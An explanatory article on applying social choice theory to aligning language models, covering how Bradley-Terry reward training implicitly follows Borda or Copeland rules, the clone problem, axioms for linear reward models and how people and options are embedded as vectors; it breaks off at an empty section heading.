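# Social choice for value alignment when options and people are represented as vectors

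## Why learning from human feedback involves a choice of voting rule

Value alignment is the task of making an AI system behave as people want it to. People want different things, so a developer who trains a system on human judgements must also decide how to combine conflicting judgements into one standard of behaviour. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such decisions. It goes back to a dispute in eighteenth-century France between Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet over how a group should elect a candidate, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in the 1950s. Research applying it to the training of language models picked up around 2023. One branch of that work, linear social choice, represents both the options and the people choosing among them as vectors, or lists of numbers.

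### From human comparisons to a trained model

The standard way to align a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A developer starts with a model that has already learned to produce text. The model generates two or more responses to a prompt, and a human annotator marks the best one. The developer then fits a reward model, a function that gives each response a single score, so that the responses annotators preferred tend to score higher. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often.

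Fitting the reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores give each option a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a 73 percent chance. The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses the same r for every annotator.

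The final step can magnify small differences in reward. The developer maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. In the ideal case, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(β·r), where r is the response's reward and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. With β at 10, a half-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of one response over another by about 148. A slight lead resulting from disagreement among annotators can therefore determine what the finished model does nearly every time.

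Some developers replace part of the human labelling with a written list of principles, which a second model uses to compare responses. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that someone still has to decide who has a say in the principles and how to combine their views.

### Majorities can run in a circle

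Suppose three annotators each rank three responses to the same prompt. In the vocabulary of social choice the responses are *options* and the annotators are *voters*. Each voter's order from best to worst is a *ranking*, and the collection of all the rankings is a *profile*. The following profile, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) traces to Condorcet's work of 1785, causes trouble:

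- Voter 1: A, B, C
- Voter 2: B, C, A
- Voter 3: C, A, B

Three voters can each have consistent preferences while two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so that the majority preferences form a cycle.

No set of scores can reproduce this majority cycle, because r(A) would have to exceed r(B), r(B) exceed r(C), and r(C) exceed r(A). If all three voters compare each pair once, the Bradley-Terry fit gives the responses equal scores, so it predicts an even split on pairs that split two to one. If the developer then collects extra labels on A against B, with the same two-to-one split, A gets the highest score. The ranking changes only because the developer showed that pair more often, since no voter has changed their mind.

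### Mistakes and differences of values

A good statistical method can average away annotators' mistakes, but annotators may also disagree because they have different values or priorities. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) separates noisy estimates of a common truth from legitimate differences of opinion of this kind.

On the noise reading, annotators disagree because some of them make mistakes. For example, one of two summaries might contain a factual error that each annotator, working independently, spots 60 percent of the time. A majority vote of three annotators then picks the accurate summary about 65 percent of the time, and a vote of 101 does so about 98 percent of the time. The outvoted annotators lose nothing, since they wanted the accurate summary too. A method for combining votes can therefore be judged solely by how often it finds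 the truth.

Suppose two responses differ in whether they joke about religion, and that 60 percent of annotators firmly prefer the joke while 40 percent firmly object. Collecting more votes would measure this split more accurately but would not remove the disagreement. Whatever the developer does, some people get a system that acts against their considered wishes. Deciding whose wishes should give way, and how far, is a question of fairness.

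Comparison data can look the same whether everyone leans weakly towards the same response or two camps hold fixed and opposite views. In either case, a 60 to 40 split gives a Bradley-Terry lead of about 0.41 points. Asking the same people the same question again would help tell the cases apart, since firm convictions would mostly stay the same while random slips would change. According to Halpern and colleagues, standard training treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise, which has worked well on tasks where people largely agree.

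Annotators with different values also have a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues describe an evaluator who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it a 6. An honest rating would make the average 5, but a rating of 0 would lower it to 4, closer to what the evaluator thinks is right. If the developer used the median, the result would be 6 either way. The method of combining ratings therefore also affects which ratings people have reason to give.

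### Plurality, Borda, Condorcet and Copeland

A *voting rule* is a procedure that takes a profile and returns an option, or a probability for each option. Reasonable rules often disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four options:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
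| 6 | C, B, D, A |

*Plurality* elects the option that the most voters rank first. Here it elects A, which 8 voters rank first, although the other 13 voters rank it last.

The *Borda rule* scores an option by how often voters prefer it to a randomly drawn rival. With four options, this is equivalent to giving 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and none for a last. B wins with 44 points.

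A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes. Here it is C, which beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner, such as the circle of three annotators. *Copeland's rule* still gives a result in such cases, because it counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins. In the circle, each option wins one contest, so all three tie.

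| Option | First places (plurality) | Borda points | Contests won (Copeland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **8** | 24 | 0 |
| B | 7 | **44** | 2 |
| C | 6 | 38 | **3** |
| D | 0 | 20 | 1 |

Few people would defend A here, but people have argued over choices like the one between B and C since the 1780s. C's supporters can argue that a majority would vote to replace B with C, but that majority is a single vote, and B does far better than C against D. Borda favours broadly accepted options over those with narrower and more intense support, which its critics say rewards blandness.

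The dispute matters for language models because, under idealised conditions, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses exactly as the Borda rule does. A developer who fits a reward model this way to the judgements of people with different values has therefore in effect chosen the Borda rule, usually without saying so. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) criticises RLHF more generally because it "does not directly engage with the social choice problem" in alignment.

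### Arrow's theorem and the alignment debate

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no procedure for combining individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet five modest conditions. The procedure must work for every possible combination of individual rankings. Its result must be a genuine ranking, which may have ties but no cycles. If every voter prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must place the first above the second. No voter may be a dictator, someone whose strict preferences always prevail. The collective order of any two options may depend only on how voters order those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

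The Borda rule fails the independence condition, as the 21 voters' rankings show. Suppose every voter who ranked D above another option moves D to last place. The Borda scores become 45 for C and 44 for B, so the winner switches from B to C even though no voter has changed how they rank B against C.

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) argued that because no voting rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, no rule is uniquely correct for training a model democratically on human feedback, and that two developers with equally representative annotators may end up with differently aligned models. Mishra also used a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, which assumes that at least two people each have some private matter on which their own preference ought to decide. Sen proved that no rule can always respect both those private preferences and the unanimous preferences of the group.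 From this Mishra concluded that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible, and recommended that developers publish their voting rules and build models for narrower groups of users.

The theorems are sound, but Mishra's use of them has weak points. In one example, 30 percent of annotators rank the first of three responses on top, 45 percent the second and 25 percent the third. Mishra says plurality picks the first, but it would pick the second. The majority preferences in that example form a cycle, with majorities of 55, 75 and 70 percent. Another example, about statements on a political party, is meant to illustrate Sen's theorem, but the rankings Mishra gives produce no conflict because one of the three statements satisfies every condition. A larger problem is the claim that any model trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Sen's theorem shows that every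 rule fails for some possible profile of preferences, but not that a rule fails for the people a developer actually asks, let alone for each of them.

Conitzer and colleagues draw a different lesson from Arrow's theorem. Since its conditions cannot all hold, they recommend relaxing independence of irrelevant alternatives. Many rules then become available, and researchers have studied their strengths and weaknesses for decades. The choice among them still matters a great deal. In an example with 23 voters and three options, each option wins under a different rule. Borda elects C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, which discards the narrowest majority in a cycle, elects B.

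The position paper proposes that developers make this choice openly. Several annotators would rank the same set of responses, the developer would combine the rankings using a rule it has named, and the reward model would then learn from the combined ranking. In a variant, the developer would first model how individual annotators rate responses, then predict the ratings of a representative sample of the population and combine those. The paper reports no trials of either design.

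Their reading of the theorem is better, because the theorem rules out a perfect procedure but still allows some procedures to be better than others. It also leads to much the same advice as Mishra's first recommendation, that developers say which rule they use. But giving up independence is a bigger problem in RLHF than in an ordinary election. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas in RLHF the model generates the rival responses, so a developer who samples a different set can change the winner, as D did above.

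### Options and voters as vectors

The rules described so far assume a complete list of options and a ranking of that list from every voter. Neither exists for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^470 possible strings of a hundred pieces, and annotators will see only a tiny fraction of them. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model has to generalise to responses nobody has compared, prompts nobody has tried and people nobody has asked. Describing each option by its features helps with this in a way that a list of names or labels cannot, because what annotators reveal about one response then carries over to others with similar features.

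An *embedding* is a list of d numbers that represents an option or a person. A voter's *utility* for an option is how much the voter values it. In the linear model, utility is the inner product of the voter's and the option's embeddings, which is found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. An option's *welfare* is the sum of all voters' utilities for it.

Take d = 2, and let the first number stand for how detailed a response is and the second for how friendly it sounds. (The numbers in a real embedding rarely have such a tidy meaning.) Ge and colleagues use the vectors (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) for three options in one of their proofs. With three voters added, they give the following utilities:

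| | Voter's vector | A = (2, 1) | B = (1, 1) | C = (0, 0) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | (2, 1) | 5 | 3 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Voter 2 | (−2, 3) | −1 | 1 | 0 | B, C, A |
| Voter 3 | (1, −3) | −1 | −2 | 0 | C, A, B |
| Welfare | | 3 | 2 | 0 | |

Voter 2 dislikes detail and likes friendliness, so the inner product of (−2, 3) with B is −2 + 3 = 1. The three rankings form the same circle as before, so majorities can still be circular when people and options are described by vectors. Utilities still identify a best option, A, which has the highest welfare. But annotators report rankings, which don't include how strong their preferences are. If voter 2 cared twice as much about everything, with the vector (−4, 6), the welfare of A would fall to 2 and that of B would rise to 3, so the best option would change even though all three rankings stayed the same.

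The vectors limit which rankings can occur. Each pair of options divides the space of possible voters into those who prefer one option and those who prefer the other. When d = 2, ten options produce 45 dividing lines through a single point, which cut the plane into at most 90 regions, each with its own ranking. Without vectors, ten options allow 3,628,800 rankings. A voting rule that takes the vectors as input can use this limit, but rules such as plurality and Borda do not.

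Reward models often have this structure already. A developer can remove the last layer of a pretrained language model, use the output of the remaining layers as the embedding of each response, and fit one vector whose inner product with the embedding is the reward. This vector has the same form as a voter's, so the developer in effect replaces all the annotators with one composite voter and trains the language model to satisfy only that voter's preferences.

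## How reward models combine conflicting preferences today

The details of the fitting affect whose views the composite voter ends up with. These details include how the developer prepares the labels, what form the reward function may take, and the loss function, a formula for how badly a set of scores fits the recorded choices.

### Why Bradley-Terry training follows the Borda order

When an annotator prefers response y to response z, the Bradley-Terry loss for that comparison is

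log(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The loss is close to zero when y scores far above z, about 0.69 when the scores are equal, and larger when z scores higher. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the total loss over all comparisons.

To find out which voting rule this amounts to, Halpern and colleagues set aside two practical limits. They assume that the developer knows P(y, z), the share of annotators who prefer y to z, for every pair, and that each response can receive any score at all. Write σ(t) for 1/(1 + exp(−t)), so that σ(r(y) − r(z)) is the share that the fitted scores predict. If every pair counts equally and the developer raises r(y) slightly, the loss changes in proportion to

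sum over rivals z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z)]

At the best-fitting scores this sum must be zero, because otherwise a small change in r(y) would improve the fit. For every response y, therefore,

sum over z of P(y, z) = sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is y's Borda score, up to a constant factor. Counting each response as tying with itself adds one half to both sides and makes the right side the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore also have a higher fitted reward.

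The 21 voters from the earlier comparison of voting rules show what the equation does and does not preserve. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all their pairwise preferences gives B a score of 0.65, C 0.33, A −0.39 and D −0.60, which is the Borda order. For B and C, the actual and fitted percentages of voters who prefer them to each rival are:

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Over D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
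| B, actual | 62 | | 48 | 100 | 70 |
| B, fitted | 74 | | 58 | 78 | 70 |
| C, actual | 62 | 52 | | 67 | 60 |
| C, fitted | 67 | 42 | | 72 | 60 |

The averages match, as the equation requires, but the individual entries do not. The fitted scores imply that 58 percent of voters prefer B to C, but a narrow majority actually prefers C. Training a language model on these scores with β at 10 then multiplies the odds of B over C by about 25.

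The derivation works only if some finite set of scores minimizes the loss. No finite set does if every annotator ranks one response above all others, because the loss keeps falling as that response's score rises. A small penalty on large scores fixes this without changing the Borda order. A harder problem is that when only a few pairs are compared, the Borda score that training approximates depends on which competing responses the developer sampled.

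### Majority labels lead to Copeland's rule

When several annotators compare the same pair, many developers keep only the majority's choice as the label and discard the vote counts before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this is common in prominent deployments.

In the same equation, once P(y, z) is always 1 or 0, summing it over the rivals counts the head-to-head contests y wins, which is its Copeland score. A step that looks like data cleaning has therefore changed the voting rule. With the 21 voters, C now comes first with three wins and B drops to second. An 11 to 10 majority for C over B now counts as much as the unanimous preference for B over D. (The scores have no finite best values here, since the majorities rank the options without cycles, but the small penalty again makes them finite.)

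### Paraphrases as extra candidates

A language model often produces the same answer in several wordings. In social choice, identical or nearly identical options are called *clones*, and adding them can change how Borda ranks the other options.

Suppose a user asks what to do about a noisy neighbour, and ten annotators rank three answers: talk to the neighbour, leave a note, or complain to the landlord.

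| Number of annotators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 6 | talk, note, landlord |
| 3 | note, landlord, talk |
| 1 | landlord, talk, note |

Talking wins with 13 Borda points, ahead of the note with 12 and the landlord answer with 5. If we add a second wording of the landlord answer, which five annotators rank just above the first and five just below it, the note wins with 21 points, ahead of talking with 19 and each landlord answer with 10. Seven of the ten annotators still rank talking above the note. But nine rank the note above the landlord answer and only six rank talking above it, so each added wording gives the note three more points than talking.

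The number of wordings in a training set usually reflects how the developer sampled and filtered responses, and has little to do with what people want. Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but near-duplicates are harder because there is no obvious threshold for treating two answers as the same.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proposed a fix in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, which Halpern and colleagues summarise. They call a training procedure robust to approximate clones if, when a response very close to an existing one is added, the two get nearly equal rewards and the rewards of the existing responses barely change. Standard Bradley-Terry training fails this test. Their alternative weights each response by the share of the response space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the set. The developer multiplies the loss for each comparison by the weights of both responses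 and adds a penalty on large rewards.

If the three answers about the neighbour each cover a third of the space, the two landlord wordings split their third, so each gets a weight of one sixth. The weighted totals are then 4.33 for talking and 4 for the note, the same 13 to 12 ratio as before the paraphrase was added. The general proof assumes that the share of annotators who prefer one response to another changes only gradually as the responses' positions in the space change.

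The repair relies on distances in the embedding to determine which answers are close, instead of requiring a judgement about which are duplicates. If the embedding places "complain to the landlord" next to "do not complain to the landlord", the method will weight opposite advice as if it were one answer. A strange response would also get a large weight simply because it has no neighbours. The method is still an improvement where the distances are sensible, because it stops the winner from depending on how many wordings of an answer the developer happened to collect.

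### When one vector has to score every response

So far, each response could have its own score. In linear social choice, as Ge and colleagues first stated it, the options' vectors are known but the voters' are not, and the voting rule must rank the options by their inner products with a single vector θ.

The vectors therefore limit the rule's output in the same way they limit voters' rankings. If three responses sit at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, a linear reward can rank them in ascending or descending order, but not in any of the other four possible orders. When the Borda order is one of those four, a linear reward model cannot reproduce it.

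Ge and colleagues test such rules against two axioms, meaning conditions that a reasonable rule ought to meet:

- *Pareto optimality*: if every voter prefers one option to another, the rule ranks the first above the second.
- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a linear reward can produce that ranking, the rule returns it.

In ordinary voting, every standard rule satisfies Pareto optimality. Borda does because if everyone prefers a to b, then anyone who prefers b to a third option also prefers a to that option. Bradley-Terry training with unrestricted scores therefore does too. Pairwise majority consistency is more demanding. Copeland's rule satisfies it, but Borda does not. The majorities among the 21 voters give the order C, B, D, A, while Borda gives B, C, A, D.

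### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

Ge and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that, for a wide range of loss functions, fitting a linear reward by minimising the loss can violate both axioms. Let ℓ(t) be the penalty when the fitted scores contradict a voter by t points, with t negative when they agree. The theorem applies when ℓ takes some value below ℓ(0) and is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. (A convex function's slope never falls.) The Bradley-Terry loss and two common alternatives, the exponential loss and the hinge loss, meet these conditions.

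The proof starts with three options at a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). A majority share p of voters rank them a, b, c, and the rest rank them c, b, a. Under a vector θ = (θ₁, θ₂), the reward is 2θ₁ + θ₂ for a, θ₁ + θ₂ for b, and zero for c. The developer can give a and b any rewards by choosing θ, so requiring rewards to be linear doesn't restrict the fit at this stage. When p is two thirds, the best Bradley-Terry fit spaces the rewards evenly, at 0.94, 0.47 and 0. The corresponding vector is θ = (0.47, 0), which puts no weight on the second feature.

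The next step adds a near-copy of each option. The copies of a and b lie a small distance ε to the left of the originals, and the copy of c lies ε to the left of c and δε above it, where δ is less than 1. The following table uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, with two voters in the majority and one in the minority.

| Option | Vector | Utility for the two voters with vector (1, 4) | Utility for the voter with vector (−1, 0) | Bradley-Terry reward |
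|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three voters prefer c′ to c, but the fitted vector, about (0.42, 0.09), gives c the higher reward, which violates Pareto optimality. The fitted vector also violates pairwise majority consistency, because two of the three voters share a ranking that the vector (1, 4) produces, and training returns a different ranking.

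For the general theorem, Ge and colleagues show that the other loss functions behave similarly for a suitable p. If each copy were at exactly the same point as its original, the total loss would be four times the loss for the three original options plus a constant, so the best vector would be the same. Moving the copies slightly moves the best vector only slightly, so c′ stays below c when ε is small enough. The published proof mistakenly gives the majority the vector (1, 1), which would rank c′ below c. The vector (1, 2/δ) produces the ranking required for the proof, so the theorem still holds.

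Linearity causes the reversal because it ties the small gap between c′ and c to all the large gaps. To put c′ above c, θ₂ would have to be more than twice θ₁. The gap between b and c would then be more than three times the gap between a and b, although the voters split two to one on both. This would make the fit to twelve disputed comparisons much worse in order to correct the comparison between c′ and c, which barely affects the total loss. With a separate score for each option, the developer could raise c′ a little. Collecting more labels from these voters would not help, since the theorem already assumes complete rankings from everyone.

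Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the length of θ. When voters disagree about a pair, a large reward gap in either direction contradicts some of them, so disagreement keeps θ short. Training then uses the available length for directions in which options are compared often or lie far apart. They show that fixing the length of θ can cause the same failure with a single voter, whose vector is (ε, 1), with ε between 0 and 1, and who ranks options at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−δ, δ). If θ must have length 1 and δ is small enough, the best fit points almost exactly along the first axis and reverses the voter's preference between the last two options.

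### Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality

Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward model satisfies pairwise majority consistency, for essentially any non-decreasing loss, if the developer penalises only disagreements with the majority. But they also prove that every linear rule that depends only on which option wins each majority contest sometimes violates Pareto optimality.

The counterexample uses five voters and nine options in four dimensions. Eight options lie one unit from the origin, in both directions along each axis, and the ninth, c*, is at (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5). A majority prefers c* to each of the other options, but no linear reward can rank c* first, because one fifth of the sum of the reward's four weights is always smaller than the largest weight in absolute value (unless all four are zero). So the rule has to place some other option above c*. For any option it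 places there, some profile has exactly the same majorities but has all five voters preferring c* to that option. A rule that uses only the majorities gives the same ranking for both profiles, so in the second it ranks that option above c* even though every voter prefers c*.

The rule that Ge and colleagues propose, *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, therefore uses the unanimous preferences as well. For first place, it goes through the options in order of Copeland score and takes the first one that some vector θ can rank at the top while respecting every unanimous preference. It fills each later place the same way, keeping the earlier places fixed. Each check tests whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution, which a computer can do quickly, and the number of checks grows with the square of the number of options. The procedure can always complete the ranking, because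 each voter's own ranking is linear and respects all the unanimous preferences. With the six options above, it returns a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, which puts c′ above c.

The rule satisfies both axioms. It also ranks an option first if a majority of voters do, and keeps a winner in first place if a voter moves it up. One drawback is that two groups of voters who produce the same ranking separately can produce a different one when pooled. Another is that a developer would have to estimate the majorities and the unanimous preferences from samples, and a small sample can easily look unanimous when the population is not.

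Pairwise majority consistency is also a much more debatable requirement than Pareto optimality. In the example with six options, it gives the two majority voters everything they want and the third voter no influence except where all three agree. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that when voters come in two types, the axiom can force the outcome to jump from one type's preferences to the other's as the split passes 50 percent. A developer might reasonably prefer a compromise that shifts gradually.

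### Larger reward models and more balanced data

Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible formula does not, in general, fix the problems caused by a linear one. With three voters and options in two dimensions, they construct violations of both axioms for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, under strictly convex losses that include Bradley-Terry. They also construct violations of Pareto optimality for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

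These results fix the size of the model first and then construct a set of options on which it fails. For polynomials of degree d, the construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 options, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. On a given finite set of options, a polynomial of high enough degree could score each option independently, and training would then follow Borda and respect unanimity. This would hold only for the options in the data, but a developer needs the reward model to score other responses too.

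Hollender and Kraiczy keep the reward linear and achieve Pareto optimality by changing the comparisons used for training. Each comparison has a direction and a length in the embedding space, given by the difference between the two options' vectors. Which option a linear voter prefers depends only on the direction, but the loss also depends on the length. Suppose the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have the same length, and at least two voters have vectors that point in different directions. Then training satisfies Pareto optimality for a class of convex losses that includes Bradley-Terry, even for pairs that are not in the data.

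When the data is perfectly even, symmetry means that each voter's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of θ and the angle between θ and that voter's vector, and it falls as the angle narrows. If θ got a unanimous preference wrong, the developer could turn it closer to every voter's vector at once without changing its length. This would lower the loss, so θ cannot have been the best fit.

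Bradley-Terry training can still violate Pareto optimality when the directions are evenly spread but the lengths vary. If the lengths are also equal, it can still violate pairwise majority consistency. The developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Covering the directions evenly is harder in an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, because the responses a model produces may leave many directions almost empty. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting comparisons or collecting extra ones, but they report no experiments and leave open how much data this would take.

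Their result may be most useful when the voters are principles. A developer might have a model compare responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and treat each principle as a voter. All three comparisons will often favor the same response, while hundreds of annotators will rarely be unanimous. A reward model that gives the higher score to a less helpful, less honest and more harmful response is clearly wrong.

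### What it costs to enforce the axioms

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, hold the embedding and the comparisons fixed and ask how far the rewards must depart from a linear formula to meet the axioms. They add a correction ε_c, called slack, to the reward of each option c, which becomes ⟨θ, x_c⟩ + ε_c, the inner product of θ with the option's vector x_c plus the slack. A linear program then finds the smallest total slack that puts the preferred option ahead by at least a set margin η in every unanimous pair and every majority pair. If the majorities form cycles, the method first drops enough majority pairs to break them, but never a unanimous pair. Unlike leximax Copeland, it does not need the voters' own rankings to be linear.

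With m options, the total slack is never more than about η·m²/4, and some profiles require half of that. This bound offers limited reassurance because it corresponds to setting θ to zero and ranking the options entirely by their corrections. It also shrinks with η, so a developer who asks for tiny margins will always find a small total. If the margin is small enough, no slack is needed when the number of options is at most one more than the number of dimensions and the vectors are in general position (for example, no three lie on a line). This guarantee does not cover language models, which generate far more responses than their embeddings have dimensions.

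Slack has another limitation, which is that a new response has no correction of its own. Only θ carries over to unseen responses. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second version of the program, which also charges θ for each pair that it fails to separate by the margin without help. They tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which groups of five people ranked four statements that a language model had written on a topic for deliberation. Each trial combined 500 questions, giving 2,000 statements, and used a text embedding with 768 dimensions. The researchers then compressed the embedding to fewer dimensions and repeated the test. The table gives the average percentage of pairs that θ alone put in the wrong order:

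| Dimensions | Method | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.2 | 22.7 | 17.5 |
| 768 | Second slack method | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 500 | Linear Bradley-Terry | 3.3 | 26.4 | 20.5 |
| 500 | Second slack method | 5.1 | 16.1 | 13.3 |
| 150 | Linear Bradley-Terry | 8.3 | 31.4 | 25.7 |
| 150 | Second slack method | 9.3 | 28.2 | 23.5 |

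On real data with the full embedding, linear Bradley-Terry training reverses only about one in 45 unanimous preferences. The slack method reduces the overall error by 16 percentage points in that setting, but its advantage shrinks quickly when the embedding is compressed. Nasipuri and colleagues report eight compressed settings, including some with a smaller data set of 100 questions. The slack method makes fewer total errors in all eight, but Bradley-Terry reverses fewer unanimous pairs in five of them, which is disappointing because the slack method is designed to enforce unanimity.

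Part of the gap at 768 dimensions may also come from how the researchers trained the Bradley-Terry model. They kept each entry of θ between −1 and 1 and stopped the optimiser after at most 100 steps. The one-voter example shows that a cap on θ can by itself reverse a preference that everyone shares, and an optimiser stopped early may not reach the best fit.

All these percentages describe the pairs that the methods were fitted to. Four statements on each of 500 questions give at most 1,500 independent differences, and θ has 768 adjustable numbers to match them, so a close fit is not surprising. Nasipuri and colleagues report no test on questions left out of the fitting, so it is unknown whether the slack method would respect more preferences on new responses. With 150 dimensions, where close fitting is harder, both methods get roughly a quarter of the pairs wrong and differ by about two percentage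 points.

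## How options and people are turned into vectors

The linear methods described so far all take existing vectors as input. A developer can compute vectors for people and options together from a table of past ratings, or vectors for the options only from their wording.

### Filling the gaps in a table of ratings

*Collaborative filtering* infers vectors for people and items from a table of ratings, without looking at the items' content. Film and shopping sites use it to make recommendations. Its best-known form is *matrix factorisation*, which gives each person i a vector v_i and each item j a vector c_j, both with d numbers, and chooses them to minimise

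sum over all known ratings of (R_ij − v_i · c_j)²

where R_ij is the rating that person i gave item j. Developers usually add a small penalty on long vectors so that the fit does not chase noise. The slides for the AAAI talk on Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, write the same idea as U = VCᵀ, where U is the table of utilities, V has one row per person and C has one row per item.

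Suppose four people have rated three films, except that Dee has not seen the third:

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Cal | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Dee | 2 | 3 | ? |

Two numbers per vector are enough to reproduce every known rating. Films 1, 2 and 3 can be placed at (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1), with Ana at (3, 2), Ben at (3, −2) and Cal at (4, 1). A person's first number is how highly they rate films in general, and the second is how far they lean towards Film 1 and away from Film 3. If Dee's vector is (a, b), her two ratings give a + b = 2 and a = 3, so her vector is (3, −1). Her predicted rating for Film 3 is 3 − (−1) = 4.

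The prediction depends on the other three people, who all put Film 2 halfway between the other two films. Real ratings are less tidy, and most of the table is empty. MovieLens 100K, a standard research data set, has 100,000 ratings from about 1,000 people on about 1,700 films, so only about 6 percent of the cells are filled. With d = 10, the factorisation uses about 27,000 numbers to fit the 100,000 ratings, and it can fit them well only if people's tastes have something in common.

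Predicting Dee's rating means combining other people's preferences, much as a voting rule does. Pennock, Horvitz and Giles made this link in *Social Choice Theory and Recommender Systems* (2000). They applied conditions like Arrow's to collaborative filtering and concluded that only very restrictive prediction methods satisfy them all. A recommender's task is easier in one respect, because it can suggest a different film to each person, while a voting rule has to choose for everyone.

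### Requiring non-negative entries

Other vectors give the same ratings, including the predicted 4. For example, the films could be at (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), with Ana at (5, 1), Ben at (1, 5), Cal at (5, 3) and Dee at (2, 4). None of these entries is negative. Film 1 and Film 3 are now two pure types, and Film 2 is an even blend of them. Ben's dislike of Film 1, previously represented by a negative number, is now represented by a small positive one.

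Without negative entries, a dimension can add to a rating but never subtract from it, so the fit may need more dimensions. In this table, 1 means that a person likes a film:

| | Film P | Film Q | Film R | Film S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Person 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Three dimensions reproduce the table exactly if vectors can have negative entries, because the last row equals the second plus the third minus the first. If negative entries are not allowed, four dimensions are needed, because contributions from different dimensions cannot cancel and each must be zero wherever the table has a zero. Since no two people like the same two films, each dimension can account for at most two of the eight ones.

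Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik need non-negative vectors because they study *distortion*, the largest possible ratio between the best achievable welfare and the welfare of the option a rule picks. This ratio makes little sense if welfare can be zero or negative. They also require the entries of each vector to sum to 1, which prevents any voter from dominating the total by having a very long vector. Their proofs assume that each voter's vector is a non-negative combination of the options' vectors, so that every voter likes at least one option.

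In the second fit, each film's vector already sums to 1. Dividing each person's vector by its own sum gives (0.83, 0.17) for Ana, (0.17, 0.83) for Ben, (0.63, 0.38) for Cal and (0.33, 0.67) for Dee. This doesn't change how anyone ranks the films, but it changes the welfare comparison. Before the division, the three films tied at 13 points each, counting Dee's predicted 4. Afterwards, Film 3 has a welfare of 2.04, Film 2 has 2.00 and Film 1 has 1.96. Film 1 falls behind because Cal, who likes it best and gives the highest ratings overall, now counts for less.

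Rescaling an option's vector can change the rankings. Dee's predicted rating for a fourth film at (0.4, 0.9) is 4.4, ahead of Film 3. Dividing the film's vector by 1.3 so that it sums to 1 lowers her rating to 3.4, behind Film 3. The division removes the part of the film's appeal that came from scoring well on both dimensions. For MovieLens, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik build both requirements into the factorisation, which is better than rescaling afterwards because the fit can partly compensate for them. The factorisation still cannot directly represent a film that is better than the others for every possible voter.

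### From a text to a vector

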